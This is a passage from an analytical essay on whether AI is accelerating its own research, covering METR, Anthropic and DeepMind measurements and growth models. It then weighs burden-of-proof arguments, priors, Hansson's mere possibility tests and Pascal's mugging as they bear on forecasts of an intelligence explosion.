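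Other indicators have similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies researchers' total output has more than doubled, assuming that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, and notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Staff surveys are weaker evidence still. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic used in a risk report, criticized its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

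A jump in capabilities can have causes other than a research feedback loop. When Anthropic's scores rose sharply earlier in 2026, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company might have caught up with its rivals or trained an unusually large model. Todd didn't think a feedback loop was the explanation at that point. METR's later investigation is stronger evidence for a feedback loop, because it covered a whole year and looked at how the work was done.

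Even if METR's result is entirely right, it shows only that the amount of research labour has risen a great deal, not whether λ is larger than β. If r were 0.9, AI could double the pace of research when companies start to use it, but growth would still slow down later unless they added more computers or people. To learn about r, researchers would have to see whether the pace keeps rising as the software improves while everything else stays fixed.

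### Google DeepMind and Kaplan on the causes of progress

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

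However, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two statements may both be true. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort just to keep its growth rate steady, and AI could be supplying the increase. That would put r close to 1. But the index would be just as steady if the extra effort came from new staff and computers, so it can't show whether AI is responsible. There is also no published measurement behind Kavukcuoglu's remark.

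Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing power it used.

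This affects estimates of how fast A has grown, because outsiders infer the growth of algorithmic efficiency from what models can do and how much computing power went into training them. If they overestimate the computing power, they underestimate the contribution of algorithms. Correcting the error would raise the estimated growth rate of efficiency, and with it the estimated returns to research, provided that the estimate of research effort stayed the same. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a warning about bottlenecks. But an important resource can still have substitutes, so the remark doesn't show whether σ is above or below 1.

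### Putting the measurements into the equations

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures in September 2026. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They use 1 for the returns to research, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Past data on training suggest a value of about 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability, on a scale tied to the Epoch index. Nobody has measured well how much a gain in capability raises the productivity of AI research. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, a one-point rise on the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive, since 1 / 6.5 is about 0.15. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the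 figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the figure has been rising.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency has grown. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates for the whole process of building a model, including 3.5 times a year and 10 times a year. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year while research inputs have tripled, the returns to research are about 2.1, the required effect falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the estimated 9 percent is already enough. Kaplan's statement about overestimated computing power is a reason to take the higher figures more seriously. On the other hand, companies have begun to devote far more computing power to running AI researchers, so research inputs have probably also grown faster than threefold.

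Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might be brief. Suppose that a training run consists of two equally expensive steps, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. If that step becomes free, the run still costs half as much as before, and progress stalls until someone improves the other step. They call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so its progress might also stay confined to those tasks and do little for the rest of the economy.

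In the standard model, researchers differ only in how much they produce. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the researcher who led the development of the original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

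Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which puts the returns for efficiency at 1.07. Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, assuming that METR's tasks show how long and short tasks are distributed in AI research. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The estimated returns for capability are 3.45, far above the threshold.

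All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. In 49 percent of them, both kinds of returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49 percent chance of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, the possible bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

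The calculation suggests that people have been tracking time horizons when efficiency matters more. Learning the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty about an explosion, while learning the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of it. The outcome depends on whichever is lower, the returns for capability or the returns for efficiency. Replacing the doubling time of 4.3 months that Tadepalli used with METR's latest figure of 3.6 months raises the returns for capability from 3.45 to about 4.1, but leaves the returns for efficiency at 1.07.

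For comparison, Tadepalli lists estimates of the returns to research from Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill. They estimate λ/β, so the threshold is 1.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
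| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, so diminishing returns don't obviously rule out an explosion. But four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates also come from periods when people did nearly all the research, and λ could be different for AI systems. Thousands of copies of one model may duplicate one another's work more than thousands of people do, or they may coordinate better.

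### Two readings of the same year

Some observers now expect an explosion soon. Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks AI research without people may be less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Extrapolations like these assume that each speed-up leads to another at least as large, which is the point in dispute. The observed doubling is a reason to take them seriously, but a temporary growth spurt would also begin with a doubling.

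The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast for AI in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had progressed in mathematics.

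That progress is strong evidence that AI can master difficult intellectual work, including work that few people can do. It is weaker evidence that AI can do research whose success can't be tested quickly. Much AI research can be, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the cost of a given result, but a full-scale test can take months and a great deal of computing power. METR's results on judgement suggest that AI is still weak at choosing what to test.

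Ege Erdil, one of the researchers behind the chess estimate, expects a longer wait than Patel. In a debate on November 27, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040, a decade after Patel expects AI to match the best experts everywhere. But he still gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, about two years after the debate.

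## Who has the burden of proof?

Patel and Erdil saw the same year of AI progress, but their forecasts still ended up years apart. When the evidence allows such different forecasts, people often argue about who has to prove their case. Believers say that nobody has shown a singularity to be impossible, and doubters say that nobody has shown that one is coming. Both are right, and each side tends to conclude that the burden of proof is on the other.

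### Three burdens with one name

In a debate, people who assert something should support it. If a tenant says there is a gas leak in the basement, the tenant has to give a reason, such as a smell. A neighbour who answers "there's no leak" has to give a reason too, but one who says "I don't know" doesn't.

The burden of proof can also mean how strong the evidence for a claim has to be. This depends on the claim's prior, which is its probability before the evidence comes in. The lower the prior, the stronger the evidence has to be. For example, gas leaks are rare and bad drains are common, so a faint smell doesn't make a leak likely.

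Finally, people need a rule for what to do while the question is open. Gas companies tell people to leave the building first and investigate afterwards, so everyone should go outside even if the tenant has convinced nobody. In a criminal court, by contrast, the defendant goes free if the prosecution fails to prove its case, even if the jury thinks the defendant probably did it.

People who disagree about AI often have different burdens of proof in mind. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a 2003 reply to five commentators, Bostrom lists three claims: machines have a substantial probability of outsmarting people within 50 years, the consequences would be immense, and the scenario therefore deserves serious attention. Ellen Jenkins agreed that it deserves attention but not that it is probable. Steve Fuller accepted the probability, but before taking the concern more seriously, he wanted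 reasons to think that ordinary middle-class people across the world would have such machines. More evidence that the machines were probable would have addressed Jenkins's objection but not Fuller's.

### The exchange between Bostrom and Nordmann

In *Welcome to a world of exponential change*, Bostrom (2006) wrote that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away seems "at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption". He added that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI involves "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". He concluded that it is important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years.

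Nordmann quotes this passage and accuses Bostrom of inferring that two outcomes are equally probable because neither is certain. He compares this to the creationist argument that schools should teach creationism as just another unproven theory because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. In his view, Bostrom thinks we should take something seriously simply because we can't rule it out, when we should be looking for better information.

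Bostrom is right that a denial needs support. "AI is impossible" is a claim about everything engineers will ever do, and "AI is thousands of years away" is a forecast over a longer period than anyone has forecast successfully. He also doesn't say that the two outcomes are equally likely. Assuming that the top card of a shuffled pack is a heart and assuming that it isn't are both unwarranted, although the second is three times as likely to be true. But "at least as unwarranted" is still a comparison of the two assumptions, and the passage gives no evidence for it.

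The passage also leaves out waits between 50 years and thousands of years. Someone who expects human-level AI in about 2300 makes neither of the assumptions Bostrom compares. Even if it's rash to expect a wait of thousands of years, that gives this person no reason to expect human-level AI by 2056.

Nordmann is right that ignorance alone doesn't set a probability. If we can't rule something out, its chance could be one in two or one in a billion. Trying to derive a probability from ignorance also gives inconsistent results. If we divide the future into "AI by 2050" and "no AI by 2050" and treat them as equally likely, AI by 2050 gets 50 percent. If we instead use four equally likely outcomes (AI by 2050, AI between 2050 and 2100, AI after 2100, and no AI ever), AI by 2050 gets 25 percent, even though we have learned nothing new about AI.

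However, Bostrom had already used almost the same words in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000) to introduce an argument with evidence. He put the processing power of the human brain at up to about 10^17 instructions a second and expected the fastest supercomputer to reach that figure before 2019. This was a good forecast, since the fastest machine of 2018 performed about 10^17 calculations a second. For the software, he suggested either copying the brain's learning methods or scanning a preserved brain in enough detail to simulate it. He admitted that nobody could rigorously estimate how long this would take, and said that people who were confident AI would remain out of reach had no rigorous estimate either.

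These were reasons to treat human-level AI within 50 years as more than a bare possibility, but the argument about software was too weak to support a precise probability. Bostrom was more cautious about a singularity. He wrote that improvements might become harder to find once researchers had made the easy ones, and that there seemed to be no clear way to predict whether this would happen.

The comparison with creationism is unfair in one important respect. Creationists dismiss overwhelming evidence for evolution because it falls short of absolute proof. Sceptics about AI had no comparable evidence in 2006 that human-level AI was far off, so Bostrom wasn't doing the same.

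Nordmann also objects to the test for status quo bias that Bostrom designed with Ord. He says it forces people who refuse to prepare for enhanced minds to justify themselves, while people who warn about global warming have to produce evidence first. But the test is about whether greater intelligence would be good, not whether engineers will achieve it, so someone could fail it and still be right that the technology isn't coming. Nordmann is at least consistent, because he also criticises opponents of enhancement who accept the burden of proof and write long arguments against it.

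### When a lack of evidence is evidence

Someone who argues from ignorance takes a failure to disprove a claim as a reason to believe it, or a failure to prove it as a reason to reject it. This isn't always a mistake. If a clear X-ray shows no fracture, a doctor can reasonably conclude that the bone isn't broken, because an X-ray would probably have shown a break. But if nobody has taken an X-ray, the doctor can't treat the lack of an image showing a fracture as evidence.

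Philosophers and mathematicians have looked for a proof that AGI is impossible since at least 1961, when Lucas published his argument from Gödel's theorem. Their failure is some evidence that no simple proof exists. It is almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive, because they would have failed whether AGI was five years away or five hundred.

### Do extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence?

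Thorstad places the evidential burden on advocates of a singularity because he considers theirs an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior that needs strong evidence to become credible. He thinks they must give "many excellent reasons" for it, and that we should have low confidence in a singularity until they do. In his view, it isn't enough to show that very fast, sustained growth is physically possible, that our evidence fails to rule it out, or that a few considerations point towards it.

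To show how strong the growth claims are, Thorstad calculates how long intelligence would take to increase a thousandfold. At 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates have still faster growth in mind, and it would have to continue while intelligence grew by several orders of magnitude. Rapid growth usually slows long before that, so a low prior seems right for this version of the claim.

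It is less clearly right for the weaker version, in which AI makes ten years' progress in two and then gets stuck. That would be an enormous event, but enormous events can still be likely. Eradicating smallpox was one of the greatest achievements in medicine, and by 1976 it was very likely to happen.

Thorstad may also be counting some of the same evidence twice. He gives the low prior as one reason for scepticism and the growing difficulty of finding good ideas as another. If sustained growth seems improbable because progress has slowed in so many other fields, these two reasons overlap.

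Evidence can look ordinary and still be extraordinarily strong. Its strength depends on how much more likely we would be to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. The odds against any particular set of winning lottery numbers are millions to one, but one line in a newspaper is enough to convince ticket holders that those numbers came up, because if the newspaper had made a mistake, it would almost certainly have printed some other set.

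### How much the prior matters

Bayes's theorem puts this in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Among 1,000 claims that each have a prior of 1 percent, about 10 are true and 990 are false. If a certain kind of evidence turns up for every true claim and one in twenty false ones, the likelihood ratio is 20. That evidence will turn up for about 10 true claims and 50 false ones, so a claim with it has about a 17 percent chance of being true. If the prior were 10 percent, the evidence would turn up for about 100 true claims and 45 false ones, and the chance would be about 69 percent.

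| Prior | After evidence 20 times likelier if the claim is true | After a second, independent piece of equal strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% |
| 10% | 69% | 98% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the claim is probably true. The table also shows that enough independent pieces of evidence can overcome a low prior. Ten news stories about the same company announcement don't count as ten pieces because they all rely on the same source.

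People also disagree about the likelihood ratio. For example, the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic would fit either an intelligence explosion or a temporary speedup. Suppose the chance of seeing such a doubling was 90 percent if an explosion had begun and 30 percent if it hadn't. That likelihood ratio of three would raise the prior probability of an explosion from 10 percent to only 25 percent.

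### Karnofsky on why our century is unusual

People usually get the prior by comparing the claim with others of its kind. Holden Karnofsky examined several such comparisons in *Forecasting transformative AI* in 2021, when he was co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He argued that AI able to automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress had about a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060 and a two-thirds chance by 2100. He also thought there was a 15 to 30 percent chance that this century would be the most important in history, in one sense or another.

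Karnofsky agrees that it's reasonable to find this claim "too wild", and says that was his own first reaction. He suggests the reaction usually comes from a simple comparison that makes the claim look very unlikely. For example, someone who says their startup will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from the vast number of startups that weren't.

The obvious way to set a prior for the claim that this is the most important century is to count all human centuries, past and future. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, and only one can be the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior falls below one in ten million.

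Karnofsky answers that we already know this isn't an average century. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and programmable electronic computers are less than a hundred years old. If humanity will eventually found a stable civilisation across the galaxy, he thinks it could reasonably happen within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about a one in 1,000 chance. He concedes that this is about a hundredth of his own figure, so some burden of proof remains.

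Another comparison uses only how long people have tried to build AGI without succeeding. The simplest formula, Laplace's rule, says that after n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). Counting from 1956, there had been 65 years of failure by 2021, so the chance of success by 2036 was 15/81, or about 19 percent. An Open Philanthropy report using more elaborate versions of this method gave best guesses of 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Karnofsky believes that AI this capable would have at least a 50 percent chance of soon replacing humans as the main force in world events, and that whatever replaced us would have at least a 50 percent chance of being able to build a galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying the 20 percent by both figures gives at least a 5 percent chance that this is the most important century.

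These comparisons lead to enormously different burdens for the same claim:

| Basis of the prior | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries of a civilisation that lasts billions of years | 1 in 10,000,000 | About 1.8 million |
| Centuries of a long human past and an equally long future | 1 in 100,000 | About 18,000 |
| Centuries in which a galaxy-wide civilisation might begin | 1 in 1,000 | About 180 |
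| Years of AI research so far, with Karnofsky's two 50 percent estimates | 5% | About 3 |

The last row is less neutral than the others because it includes Karnofsky's own judgements about what advanced AI would do. Even the figure for AI research depends on what counts as trying. If people had been trying to build AGI since civilisation began 10,000 years ago, Laplace's rule would give only a 0.15 percent chance of success by 2036. But the Open Philanthropy report also measured effort in researchers' time and in computing power. Karnofsky points out that, on either measure, a large share of the total effort will come in the next few decades, even with such an early starting date.

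He makes a good case that the burden is lighter than it first seems. But he is mainly defending the prediction that very capable AI will arrive within a century, while Thorstad doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate. Someone could reasonably accept both arguments.

### Past growth, past inventions and past forecasts

How heavy the burden seems depends on how far back one looks at economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than two centuries, which makes growth of 30 percent a year seem far-fetched. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly accelerated. Karnofsky cites a model that extends this longer trend and reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though he warns against relying on it as a forecast. His caution is sensible, since von Foerster's population curve also extended a long acceleration and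 failed within decades.

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, rejects economic growth as a measure of technical progress. He attributes the take-off in growth after 1750 to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour. He instead compares his grandmother's lifetime with his own. She was born in the 1880s, died in the 1960s, and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress than she had, apart from computing and reproductive medicine.

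This comparison is a useful reminder that a steep curve for computer chips doesn't describe technology as a whole. But the result depends heavily on which inventions one chooses. One reader answered with a long list of changes since about 1957, from heart pacemakers to satellites, and said he had shared Nordmann's impression until he started writing them down. The comparison is also weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could follow a period of slow progress if AI made research much easier to automate.

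People also often compare predictions of AGI to past forecasts that failed. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal extraction was doubling and concluded that human thought accelerated in the same way. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that he expected technical progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Karnofsky accepts that AI researchers expected too much between 1956 and 1973, but argues that people now exaggerate how bad those forecasts were. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. So there have been fewer failed predictions of AGI than people often think, and they are a weak basis for a very low prior.

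No single comparison is correct for every purpose. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons, for example, can be compared with other smokers or with other runners. The most useful comparisons are with cases that share the cause that would produce the outcome. For an intelligence explosion, those are cases where a technology speeds up work on its own successors, as when engineers use computers to design better chips. Most past centuries and failed startups have no such feedback. When several comparisons seem reasonable, giving the whole range of priors is better than picking one and demanding that everyone else refute it.

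### Transformationalists and skeptics

People who assign the same probability to a claim may also disagree about how sure one should be before asserting it. Fisher and Severini call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics", and divide both groups by how much risk of error they tolerate.

Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the transformation is inevitable. Weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-range forecasts but expect growth to level off. Strong skeptics distrust such forecasts altogether. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, limited his estimates of AI's effects to the next ten years.

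People can err by believing a forecast that turns out to be false or by ignoring one that turns out to be true, and guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. Acemoglu's limit protects him from being badly wrong about 2050, but it doesn't help someone designing a power station that will still be running then. If two people both give a singularity a 15 percent chance, one may call it unproven and the other a serious prospect. More evidence might change their estimates, but it wouldn't settle their disagreement about how probable a singularity must be to count as a serious prospect.

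Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have a heavy burden of proof. To show that AGI is coming, they have to argue that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history is a reliable guide over long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Strong transformationalists also have to be certain of all this. This is a powerful objection to people who say that a singularity is inevitable, because nobody has grounds for certainty about any of it.

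The list is too demanding for everyone else, though. A system that did nearly all intellectual work would transform society whether or not philosophers agreed that it was truly intelligent, and a short burst of progress might be enough to produce such a system. Fisher and Severini also say that the answers to these questions can't be scientifically proven. They may be right, but measurements of how much AI speeds up research are still evidence about where technology is heading.

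Skeptics' models need support too. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has long argued with Kurzweil, used an S-curve (which rises quickly and then flattens) to predict that internet use would level off at around 72 percent. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90 percent. Fisher and Severini use this example to argue that assuming growth will flatten deserves the same scrutiny as assuming it will continue.

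Another reason to be strict about claims that AGI is inevitable is that they can help make themselves true. Governments and companies that believe AGI is certain to arrive have a strong incentive to build it before their rivals do, which can make its arrival more likely.

### When is someone shifting the burden?

Shifting the burden of proof means making a claim without supporting it, then treating other people's failure to refute it as support. The charge is fair against someone who says that a singularity will happen and answers every doubt by asking for proof that it won't, or someone who says that AGI is impossible and whose only evidence is that nobody has built it.

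The charge of shifting the burden of proof is unfair once someone has given serious reasons and asks critics to answer them. Bostrom's sentence about unwarranted assumptions looks like an attempt to shift the burden on its own, but much less so alongside the argument about hardware and software that followed it in 2000. Chalmers gave a numbered argument for each step towards superintelligence, so someone who rejects his conclusion should say which premise is false or poorly supported, as Thorstad did. Landgrebe and Smith accept a burden of their own when they call AGI mathematically impossible, and they wrote at length to meet it.

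It is harder to notice when people switch from one kind of burden to another. "You can't prove it's impossible" is a good answer to someone who says a singularity is impossible, but not to someone who says one is unlikely. Doubters can make the same mistake. If a researcher says that a 10 percent chance of an intelligence explosion is enough to justify studying its risks, replying that nobody has shown an explosion to be likely doesn't answer the argument, because the researcher has already granted that it probably won't happen.

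The burden of proof also depends on who can get the evidence. In English law, a driver accused of driving without a licence has to show that they had one, because it is far easier for the driver to produce a licence than for the prosecution to prove that none exists. Similarly, it is easier for AI companies than for outsiders to support claims about whether AI is speeding up AI research, because the companies hold much of the best evidence. Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence from the public, so outsiders can't reasonably be expected to refute what the company says about its own acceleration. The same applies to Google DeepMind's report that it saw no significant speed-up.

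## When is a mere possibility a good enough reason to act?

People often have to decide what to do before either side in a dispute has met its burden of proof. They can't take precautions against everything that might happen, so they need a way to choose which possibilities deserve a response, even when they can't say how likely any of them are.

### Hansson's mere possibility arguments

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson studied this problem in debates about nanotechnology. Risk analysts usually estimate the probabilities of well-understood dangers, such as an accidental explosion. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, pointed out that they can do very little with machines that nobody has built and that may never work. People then argue about what could happen. Hansson calls this a mere possibility argument, and it has two forms:

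- **Negative:** A can lead to B. B should not happen. So we should not do A.
- **Positive:** A can lead to B. B should happen. So we should do A.

A mere possibility can be a good enough reason to act. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. Hansson thinks he should listen, although there is no reason to believe that this pistol is loaded. It's easy to agree, since the visitor loses nothing by putting it down. But people have died playing with guns they thought were empty, so the danger in this example is not quite a bare possibility.

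Now suppose researchers are developing tiny devices to carry drugs to the organ that needs them, and someone wants to stop the research because the devices might turn out to be toxic after years of use. Hansson finds this argument much less persuasive. The devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments, and stopping the research would give up that possibility.

The general problem is that anyone can construct an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action could cause a social conflict that ends in war, but inaction could too, so this possibility doesn't help us choose between them. People also tend to consider only the possibilities that someone has already raised, or only those that suit their own side.

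### Two tests and a procedure

Hansson proposes two tests. In the test of alternative effects, we look for an opposite effect of the same action. If that effect is no less plausible than the original one and at least as important, the argument based on the original effect fails. For example, people might use brain implants to control someone's behaviour, but they might also use them to restore paralysed patients' movement. If the two effects are equally important, they cancel out, and the argument gives no reason to act either way.

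The test of alternative causes is to ask whether the outcome is just as plausible without the action. Critics said nanotechnology could widen the gap between rich and poor. Hansson answers that any useful new technology could do this, including whatever researchers would work on instead. Enthusiasts said nanotechnology could cheaply remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology, and nobody knew which would succeed.

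In 2011 Hansson made the tests part of a five-step procedure:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Ask scientists to examine them, which may refute some and make others more precise.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. A possibility is more serious if it is new, if its effects have no limit in space or time, and if it would disturb a complex system.
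5. Imagine looking back on the decision from each of the futures that might follow, and choose an action that would be defensible in all of them.

The second step matters because the tests apply only to arguments about which people know almost nothing. Once there is evidence that one effect is more likely than its opposite, people should use that evidence.

### "Stop it" and "hurry"

The argument that we should stop AI research because it could lead to a ruinous singularity fails the test of alternative effects. The same research might prevent ruin, for example by producing a vaccine against an engineered virus that would otherwise kill nearly everyone. If all we know is that each outcome is possible, we can't say that the research is more likely to cause ruin than to prevent it, and preventing a catastrophe is just as important as not causing one.

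The argument for acting on a mere possibility fails unless someone shows that AI is more likely to cause ruin than to prevent it. Campaigners try to show this. The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence cited leading experts who expect such systems within ten years and warn that nobody knows how to control one. People can investigate these claims, so the call relies on more than a mere possibility.

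An argument for a worldwide halt to AI research can pass the test of alternative causes even if an argument for a halt by one company fails it. If everybody stopped, no superintelligence could take over, so this kind of ruin depends specifically on the research. If only one company stopped, its rivals could still build the same systems, as Vinge argued about countries, and the danger might be almost as great. The company might still have a good reason to stop if it were far ahead or if others would follow its example, but it would need to know something about its rivals to judge this.

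The opposite argument is that a singularity could cure all disease, so we should hurry. But hurrying could also cause ruin, and avoiding that is at least as important as curing disease. There may also be other ways to cure diseases, such as ordinary biology, or specialised AI systems that predict the shapes of proteins but couldn't start an intelligence explosion. The argument can be narrowed to say that if advanced AI would bring cures sooner than anything else, people who could have lived will die in every year of delay. Anyone who relies on this needs to estimate how much sooner the cures would come and how much danger hurrying would add.

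Both arguments also leave out the options between stopping and hurrying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, so people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an obvious interest in AI being built, but he is right that there are more than two options. A developer who applies Hansson's last step, and imagines looking back from a ruined world or from one where nothing much happened, may find careful testing easier to defend in both cases than stopping or hurrying.

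### Hansson's criticism of speculative ethics

Hansson is more critical of speculation in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020). He accepts far-fetched examples in basic moral philosophy if the theory under discussion is meant to cover them. In applied ethics, which aims to help people make real decisions, he considers them harmful if they distract from urgent problems. He shares Nordmann and Rip's complaint that ethicists are preoccupied with mind-reading.

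He also argues that nobody has to take every mere possibility seriously. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all the natural water on earth into more of itself. Chemists found its alleged properties very implausible, and researchers soon showed that it didn't exist. Roache, who had appealed to the value at stake, gave the example of a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider in case it destroyed the earth. Hansson replies that particles from space with at least as much energy hit the planet all the time.

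His most detailed example is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Scientists can't prove that it never does. But they have compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people and found no difference in autism rates, and nobody has described a plausible way for the vaccine to cause it. It is equally possible, in the sense that nobody can rule it out, that the vaccine protects against autism.

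An intelligence explosion has at least a plausible mechanism, so people can't dismiss it the way they dismissed polywater. They also can't check it as thoroughly as a vaccine, because there are no past singularities to study.

Hansson also describes how biologists handled the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 they voluntarily put off some of the work. At a conference the following February, they agreed that the dangers were manageable, and then resumed with safeguards. Hansson argues that fears of genetic modification persisted after the evidence no longer supported them, and that some activists still treat the technology as largely unknown. But the story is also encouraging, because the scientists acted on little more than a possibility, lost about seven months and used the time to find out more.

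### How the stakes count

The usual way to combine stakes with likelihood is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose a singularity would end all disease, and hurrying would bring it a year sooner. Disease kills roughly 55 million people a year, so hurrying would save about that many lives. Now suppose hurrying would also raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million lives, which is more than hurrying would save. Hurrying would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of extinction by less than 55 million / 8 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. If the singularity had only a 50 percent chance of ending disease, that threshold would fall to about 0.34 percentage points.

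The calculation shows why a possibility alone isn't enough reason to act. Both arguments start from real possibilities, and the answer changes with a fraction of a percentage point that nobody has measured. The calculation is still useful because the two sides can use it to see what they disagree about. The answer also depends on who counts, and the example includes only people alive today. If humanity might otherwise survive for millions of years, and future people count equally, even a very small increase in the chance of extinction outweighs a year of cures.

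### Pascal's mugging

This way of counting has the awkward consequence that a very unlikely claim can justify acting if the stakes it describes are large enough. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a modern version, which he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your money and says that otherwise he will use magical powers to kill 10^30 people. If you give him one chance in 10^20 of telling the truth, the expected loss from refusing is 10^30 / 10^20 = 10 billion lives, which is more than everyone on earth, so you should apparently pay. If you think his story is less likely than that, he can name a bigger number.

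If we followed this reasoning, the wildest stories would determine everything we do, and ordinary evidence would hardly matter. There are several replies, but none is entirely satisfactory.

One reply is that a claim should become less credible as it gets bigger. If a threat to kill a thousand times as many people is also a thousand times less likely to be true, the stranger gains nothing by raising the number. This reply works well against someone who can pick any number, but less well when the number comes from an independent estimate, such as how long the earth will be habitable.

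Another reply is Hansson's test of alternative effects. The stranger might instead be testing people, and might kill everyone only if you pay. If you can't tell which story is more likely, they cancel out. But if you find one even slightly more plausible, the vast number of lives at stake again determines what you should do.

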